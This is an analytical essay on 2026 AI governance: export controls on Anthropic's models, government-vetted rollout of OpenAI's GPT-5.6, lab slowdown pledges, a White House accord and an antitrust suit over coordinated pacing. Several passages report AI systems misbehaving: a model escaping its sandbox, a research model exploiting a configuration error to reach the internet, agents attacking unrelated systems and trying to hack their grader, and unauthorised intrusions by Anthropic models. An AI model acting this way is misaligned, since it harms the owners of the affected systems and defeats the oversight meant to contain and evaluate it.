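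Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it probably disrupted work inside the lab, unlike an ordinary launch delay. Customers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

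Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. On the day of the order, it wrote that officials had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Its later tests supported the objection, since less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in the Amazon report as nothing new.

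It was therefore unclear why the government had restricted only Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the restriction as punishment. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extremely worried about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. The motive also mattered to other labs, because OpenAI could ignore a feud between Anthropic and the White House but was likely to be restricted next if the government had decided to restrict models with strong hacking abilities.

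### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks meeting officials and training a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

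Lutnick attached conditions to the lifting of the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its promises. This standing threat resembles the recurring penalty in the repeated game. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

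Anthropic went further, promising to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It also wanted the same rules for every frontier developer. That is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic, because a lab that has to wait for government tests loses less business if its rivals have to wait too.

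### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, citing Politico, reported that the company had not originally planned to restrict the model.

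The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request. On June 24 Altman told employees about the limited preview, and the next day he wrote to them that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in practice, OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback. The preview began on June 26.

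OpenAI's safety framework did not call for such tight limits. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chromium, GPT-5.6 Sol found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level of hacking ability. The company still favored a phased release, because tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI cooperated for the time being because it thought this was the best route to a broad release.

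While the government ran more tests, OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company for general release, which followed two days later. A White House official denied that the administration had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

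Lutnick had put it differently a week earlier, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The two statements are narrowly compatible, because Anthropic was under a binding order while OpenAI had a request it was legally free to ignore. The official did not say what OpenAI might have risked by ignoring it.

### Whether the order made the request credible

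The order to Anthropic probably made the request to OpenAI harder to refuse. Axios reported that Lutnick, who had signed the order, discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman two days before the launch and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. That made it an obvious candidate for a similar order. OpenAI then accepted stricter terms than it had expected.

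Other evidence points to a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline. A source told Axios that the government had not become stricter in general and stepped in because of what GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI had also chosen a limited release for GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, when no rival was under a government order.

Strong hacking ability did not always lead to a restriction. On June 22, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Both models were limited to vetted users, but OpenAI met far less political resistance than Anthropic, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

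OpenAI began consulting the government before the order to Anthropic, so the order can't explain those talks, but it may well explain why OpenAI agreed to let officials approve its customers one by one. There is no public evidence that anyone explicitly threatened the company. The government's inconsistency may even have made OpenAI more cautious, since a lab that can't tell what will trigger an order has reason to agree to more than the law requires. Ball called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and other critics told Fortune that it let officials favor some companies over others and gave companies no way to appeal.

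### Who gained while a rival was restricted

The two restrictions overlapped for only five of the 27 days. Anthropic alone was restricted from June 12 to June 26, and OpenAI alone from July 1 to July 9. The overlap was too short to show whether a joint restraint between the two labs would have lasted.

OpenAI gained most visibly from Anthropic's absence. On June 22 it announced expanded cybersecurity partnerships in seven countries, including Japan, Germany and France, and with the EU. Anthropic could not legally give its newest models to any of those customers. On July 1 a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos but had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

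OpenAI had never promised to hold back along with Anthropic, so this was not a defection. It may not have been opportunistic either, since partnerships in so many countries are hard to arrange in ten days and OpenAI had probably planned at least some of them before June 12. Anthropic later had a smaller advantage when Fable 5 returned to the market eight days before the general release of GPT-5.6. The timing depended on the Commerce Department, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose it to get ahead.

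The June order and request applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google, Meta and xAI could keep releasing models freely. In theory, they could have gained customers from both companies. Reporting on the restrictions does not show whether any of them did, or whether any launched a model early to take advantage.

### From single deals to standing arrangements

After the June cases, officials began building a more permanent system. CNBC reported on July 17 that the government was now deciding, through a program called Gold Eagle, which organizations could get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The labs had previously chosen these partners themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program, Daybreak. They would now need the government's approval before including a partner in a launch,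 according to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report.

The June executive order had described the choice of partners as joint and voluntary, and the White House still called participation voluntary. CNBC's account came from two unnamed people, but it is plausible because officials had approved GPT-5.6's first customers only weeks earlier.

In the same executive order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Anthropic promised on June 30 to take part. A clearinghouse gives rival labs a common place to report what their models find, but does not require them to discuss when they will release those models.

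The testing framework was due at the start of August. The White House announced on August 3 that it had met the deadline but would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

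Sources told Axios that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It left out open models. The framework therefore covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Nvidia develop open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The review would exempt the models that companies cannot withdraw after release. A lab could avoid review by publishing its model's parameters, but it would then be giving away a product it normally sells.

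In September the government extended its requests to foreign safety testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it complied.

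This request may have reduced safety. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, and Anthropic had cited that work when defending the model. If British testers have to wait, fewer independent experts examine a model before customers start using it.

### The government as the hub

Over the summer, the American government increasingly became the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. In June it dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI on different terms, though each could learn of the other's restrictions from public announcements. By September it was asking both companies for the same thing.

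No public evidence shows that Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their releases with each other that summer. Both joined the same government discussions in August, but those were about how officials would test models. The clearest direct cooperation between rival developers was Anthropic's work with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. They proposed to score each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

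A shared scale would make it harder for officials to take a model off the market over a minor flaw, which makes it attractive after what happened to Fable 5. It would not determine when companies release models. Anthropic invited other developers to join this work but did not name OpenAI among its partners.

The government also had aims that the hub of a cartel would not have, such as protecting American computer systems and keeping powerful models from foreign militaries. None of its known measures that summer limited training. It also treated the labs unequally. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and argued that industry needs clear and consistent rules. If rules depend on each company's relations with officials, a lab may gain more from winning their favor than from holding back alongside a rival.

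The June restraint lasted only as long as the government wanted it to. Fable 5 became available again the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, and GPT-5.6 was generally released two days after its clearance was reported. Unlike American steel producers in the 1930s, Anthropic and OpenAI gave no public sign of continuing the restraint on their own until September, when their chief executives began to endorse a slower pace.

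## The slowdown pledges and the White House accord of autumn 2026

The summer restrictions governed only what two labs could sell. In the autumn, the heads of four labs endorsed the more demanding step of slowing the development of new models. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused or delayed some of that work. But the labs never agreed on how much to slow down, and the White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 set no limit on pace.

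### The employees' argument

The labs' own staff were the first to make the case for slowing down together. In an open letter dated July 28, a group of 1,134 employees argued that no lab can slow down alone. They therefore wrote to the US government rather than to their own managers, asking it to back an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves.

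The letter's argument that a lab can't slow down alone is convincing for a slowdown of many months, but less so for a short one. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August without needing a promise from any rival. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, traced the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The letter also gave executives a convenient excuse to keep racing until somebody else acted.

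Before Amodei published anything on pacing, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company might slow its most advanced work and would try to coordinate with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The article noted that an industry-wide agreement could raise antitrust issues.

### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program grading them.

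The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. The case for joint restraint depends on the problem being shared, because if only one lab's models were dangerous, only that lab would need to slow down.

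Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that current models offer almost endless material for such research. He estimated that even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

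His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

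He did not insist that the steps be taken in strict order, and he expected some to be much harder than others. The first step makes cheating easier to detect but slows nobody down, and the second is the joint restraint itself. The legal difficulty was hypothetical until six days later, when four subscribers filed the antitrust suit over the slowdown.

Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and letting third parties confirm that this has happened. The definition gives no figure for "adequate" time, so a lab could claim to meet it at almost any speed.

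### Nine hours of agreement, and a dare

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, endorsed it within about an hour with the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Hassabis said more cautiously that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz, who set out this timeline, pointed out that the four had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

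Statements like these are easy to make, and a lab that intended to race would have good reason to post the same words, because it would also want its rivals to slow down. The statements may still have done some good. Whether labs race can depend on what they expect of one another, and four public endorsements in one day gave each lab some reason to expect restraint from the others.

Altman did name something OpenAI would give up. He told Fortune that the company would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported his view that the shift toward safety would require a sacrifice, but one worth making to maintain confidence in American developers. By the end of the month, OpenAI was still reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in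 private funding, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

In a post late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was either regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop" (psychological operation). Berkowitz's article appeared the next morning, 51 days before the midterm elections.

A lab that takes up the dare and slows down before any law requires it gives some evidence that it means what it says. But refusing doesn't show that a lab is insincere, because it may believe the employees' argument that going first means losing. Sacks made a similar argument when he warned, as others did, that a slowdown would let foreign competitors catch up.

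### What the accord requires

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another.

According to Mascellino, the accord calls for four layers of oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

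1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
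4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

Recent events prompted the passage on hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

A company could meet all of these requirements while training as fast as its chips allowed. The accord limits neither the pace of development nor the release of models. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". In the repeated game, the penalty F is zero, and the companies made no promise about pace that they could break. They did commit to the accord's measures whether or not those measures become law.

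Nvidia also signed the accord. The company earns more when labs spend more on computing, so Huang is unlikely to have signed anything he expected to slow them down. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and seemed to regard the matter as closed.

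The regular meetings on safety standards may matter more in the long run than the four layers. Like the steel producers of the 1930s, the labs now have a standing reason to meet, with the president's approval. But the meetings are about standards and best practices, and companies can agree on how to test a model without discussing when they will train the next one.

### What each lab did next

OpenAI had stopped work again before Brockman signed. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which reported the restart on October 24.

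This was a safety pause, and OpenAI later said it had hurt the company's competitive position. But it is much weaker evidence that the pledges were working. The pause came soon after Altman's endorsement, but a security failure set it off, as one had in August, before any lab had made a pledge. OpenAI might well have paused even if Amodei had never written his essay.

Customers would not have noticed a slowdown. At its developer conference on September 29, during the pause, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. During the keynote, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI has been better at stopping after an accident than at slowing down to prevent one.

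Anthropic started working with embedded evaluators during the autumn and announced two further steps on November 30. One was to move the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay Parekh put at six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period "as an experiment", a phrase quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. As worded, the rule allows the company to use the model for safety research or sell it during those two weeks. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

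Neither step followed from a particular accident, as far as outsiders can tell. Amodei said Anthropic acted to show that it believed in the rules it was asking for, so its steps have a better claim than OpenAI's pauses to count as pacing. They are also harder to assess. A run that stops halfway has plainly been interrupted, but one that starts late may have been delayed by something else, such as a shortage of chips or unfinished research, and only Anthropic knows what its schedule would otherwise have been.

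Google, by contrast, released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, which the testing company Artificial Analysis counted as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. This did not break any promise, because Hassabis had endorsed a slowdown without accepting a limit. Google may also have finished much of the training before September. But its releases show no clear sign of slowing, and neither Google nor SpaceXAI seems to have announced a pause like those of the other two labs.

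Anthropic announced its delay and its waiting period 12 days after Google released Gemini 4 Neon. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's restraint had depended on Google's, as in a grim trigger strategy, they should have responded to Google's launches by speeding up. Perhaps both labs have their own reasons for holding back and would do so whatever Google did, or perhaps they have given up so little that a rival's launches make no difference.

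### Evaluators inside the labs

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it starts using a new model to help develop the next one on the fifth day or the fifteenth. Embedded evaluators are supposed to make this possible to check. In his September essay, Amodei suggests groups such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, for this role. He cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

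Evaluators with the same access as employees could examine the training process as well as the finished model. A forbidden use of a new model would probably leave traces in the records of which jobs ran on which computers. Rivals could then learn of a defection at once rather than months later. This would make defections much easier to deter, provided the evaluators look in the right place and somebody acts on what they find.

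They would also have to make difficult judgments, because Anthropic's rule bans research "aimed at" improving capabilities, and the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. A delay in starting a training run is easier to check, because evaluators can see whether the computers are running it.

A company that chooses, pays and can replace its evaluator has some influence over the evaluator's conclusions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal for regulation to address this. Developers above a certain threshold would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Bank supervisors are even more independent of the companies they examine, because they work for the regulator.

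The accord's outside auditors are a weaker version of the evaluators in Amodei's plan, who would verify commitments and report incidents. The auditors assess whether a company's safety controls work, not whether it has kept a promise about pace. They report to a committee of the company's own board. The board may want to know if its managers are cutting corners, but a rival deciding whether to keep holding back would learn nothing. To deter cheating between labs, at least the finding that a lab has broken its word has to reach the other labs or a government that can punish it.

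*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, shows what a fuller arrangement might look like. It sets out four versions, each triggered when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails.
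- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's pauses come closest to the first version, although they were prompted by security incidents rather than failed tests. The September endorsements pointed toward the second but did not supply the conditions. The third would give members a common source of information about one another, as Fides did for European cartels. One lab's failure would also harm its rivals most under this version, and the proposal names antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

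OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so a shared record of it could show how fast each lab is progressing. However, OpenAI would be reporting on itself, and a lab might speed up if the figures showed that a rival was only just ahead.

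### Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned from what labs should do to what the law should require of them. He proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He also proposed giving the government the power to block risky training.

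The speed limit is the most specific of these. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. In AI research, each model helps build a better one, which then helps build the next even faster. Companies could keep training models during the wait.

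That freedom also limits what the rule can achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The 60-day wait in Amodei's proposed law postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait postponed it by 37. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Waiting slows researchers little because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

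A cruder calculation gives a similar result. Häggström assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, likens Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a precipice who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction, but would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

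These criticisms concern the length of the wait more than the idea of one. A waiting period has an advantage as a joint restraint because an evaluator needs little more than a calendar and a record of how the lab used the model to check compliance. A lab might try to evade the wait by improving a model in many small steps, none of which counts as a new frontier model. Legislators would have to close that loophole, but they could lengthen the wait later without designing a new system.

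On the same day, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at a series of thresholds that their safeguards were good enough before going further, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI wants the same rules for every lab because, as the employees argued in July, a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

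Thresholds match the danger better than a fixed number of days, since a harmless model could pass quickly and a dangerous one might never pass. They also leave more open to dispute. OpenAI has not settled where the first threshold lies or how a lab would pass it, and every lab would have a commercial interest in both decisions.

### Restraint, capture or talk

Supporters can point to sacrifices that the law did not require. OpenAI stopped its most important work twice in two months and postponed selling shares, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks while Google kept launching models. Anthropic has also let in evaluators who could eventually confirm its claims about itself. Amodei adds a reason why restraint might spread without any threat of punishment. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and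 says those companies take much more interest in a practice after a few such messages. If he is right, caution helps a lab hire, and holding back puts it at less of a disadvantage than the simple game assumes.

The evidence for restraint is good, but outsiders can't yet verify much of it. The public knows about the pauses mainly from the labs' own disclosures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that other labs' imitation of Anthropic helps overall. Mowshowitz argues that by staying near the front to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race as well as to copy its safety practices, which Mowshowitz considers far from sufficient.

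Those who suspect regulatory capture argue that the leading labs would gain from the rules and the slowdown. A trillion-dollar company can meet requirements for audits, evaluators and regular reports more easily than a new competitor can, and a slower race helps whoever is ahead. The leading labs also have better access to the people writing the rules. In August, smaller labs were unhappy about the White House's unpublished testing framework. Critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's restraint. Its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh, citing Reuters.

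One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks. The content of Amodei's proposals is better evidence, and much of it fits the charge poorly. A company trying to protect itself through regulation would normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies that obey it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability. Anthropic's earlier proposal also applied only above a threshold meant to single out models that could cause a catastrophe, which would spare most small firms but still burden one that was about to catch up.

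Sacks's own test also counts partly against his charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic did slow down without waiting for a law, if only by weeks. The suggestion of an election stunt looks even less plausible, since Amodei published his most detailed proposals almost four weeks after the vote. Sacks nevertheless called the November plan "regulatory capture" too, Axios reported in December. Anthropic may be sincere and also stand to profit. But the capture charge better explains why a lab would ask for rules than why it would delay its own training before getting them.

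The remaining possibility is that the pledges were empty and competition will erode them. The money involved makes this plausible. On the day of the accord, as Basu noted, Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Google's conduct that autumn seems to fit this view, as does the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone and the 14 that Anthropic accepts on its own.

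Yet if the employees' argument is right, even a sincere lab would show this gap, because it can manage a short wait alone but a long one only if its rivals have to wait too. The commitments have also grown so far. In September the labs offered endorsements, and by the end of November one of them had a waiting period and a postponed training run. They have not yet had to hold back when doing so would seriously hurt them, for instance while a rival with a clearly better model took their customers. Anthropic's postponed run is due to begin in January, and its evaluators will be able to see whether it does and what the company does with the finished model during the first 14 days.

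## The antitrust suit over the slowdown

Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after the heads of the four labs endorsed a slower pace. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in Northern California, the plaintiffs argue that those endorsements formed an illegal agreement among competitors. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives each lab's lawyers a reason to block any promise to its rivals.

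### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Their only claim is under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction, as Levine (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*.

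Stan (2026) pointed out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or insider testimony, which cartel cases often rely on. They treat Amodei's September essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and describe the result as an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the labs' safety fears are fake.

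The plaintiffs also allege that less visible coordination began earlier. They cite the July letter, in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also cite a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

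The subscribers argue that they are being overcharged even though the price hasn't gone up, whereas price-fixing plaintiffs usually point to a price increase. In their view, a subscription buys future improvements as well as today's model, so the same fee buys less when progress slows. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less than it would otherwise have been, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and triple damages would come to $720 million.

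The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, because models take months to develop. That is a serious problem for their damages claim, since they would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Their case for an injunction is easier to make because it requires only a threatened loss.

By October 3 the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' a day later. The first case conference, before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, is set for December 23.

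### Whether the labs made an agreement

The plaintiffs must first prove that the labs agreed to slow down and did not merely behave alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, telephone and internet subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case in 2007 because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Likewise, a lab that slows down because it fears its own models breaks no antitrust law, even if its rivals do the same in the same week. The plaintiffs accept this and, as Huamani reported, object only to labs taking a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint.

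An agreement does not have to be written or secret. The most useful precedent for the subscribers is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients, and demanded that they make rival cinemas charge higher prices for later showings. Each distributor could see that the plan would work only if the others joined, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another.

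Amodei's essay was also an open invitation to competitors, and three of them responded favorably the same day. But unlike the film distributors, who then changed their contracts in the same way, the labs have behaved quite differently from one another. Anthropic postponed a training run, OpenAI paused after security failures, and Google kept releasing new models. These differences make it harder to argue that all four were following a common plan.

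It is also unclear what they accepted. According to the plaintiffs, Altman committed OpenAI to outside evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, but the common limits on progress were part of the second step. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but he gave no figure or date.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the executives wrote about antitrust law as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei thought the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", Fortune reported. The exchange is weak proof, because a company that wants to obey the law also asks whether its plans are legal, and the "confidence" Altman meant was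 about safety.

The July working group could matter more to the case than anything the executives posted. Its members probably faced little legal risk if they compared methods of testing models, but evidence that they discussed when to start training runs would be much closer to ordinary cartel evidence. The plaintiffs can demand the group's records only if the case survives an early motion to dismiss. SpaceXAI was not among the three companies Lehane mentioned, so the case against it seems to depend heavily on Musk's three-word endorsement.

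Conditional promises to slow down carry more antitrust risk than unconditional ones. In an essay published before the end of June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A player in a repeated game would start cooperating with such an offer, but a company might also use one to invite rivals to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using an earnings call to describe the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major rival. The FTC could act without proving that the rival had agreed, but private plaintiffs suing under Section 1 have to prove an agreement.

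### Whether safety counts as a defense

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court has to decide which legal standard to apply. Some agreements, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A court might automatically condemn an agreement to pause. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such an agreement is, in form, a deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts ordinarily treat limits on output as illegal per se. The Supreme Court repeated that rule in a 1984 case about televised college football, but applied the rule of reason because teams can't stage a league without some cooperation. Labs can build models without one another's help, so they would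 have to argue that a slowdown itself, like a football season, requires rivals to cooperate.

Even under the rule of reason, the labs could struggle to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not ask a judge to decide otherwise for their profession.

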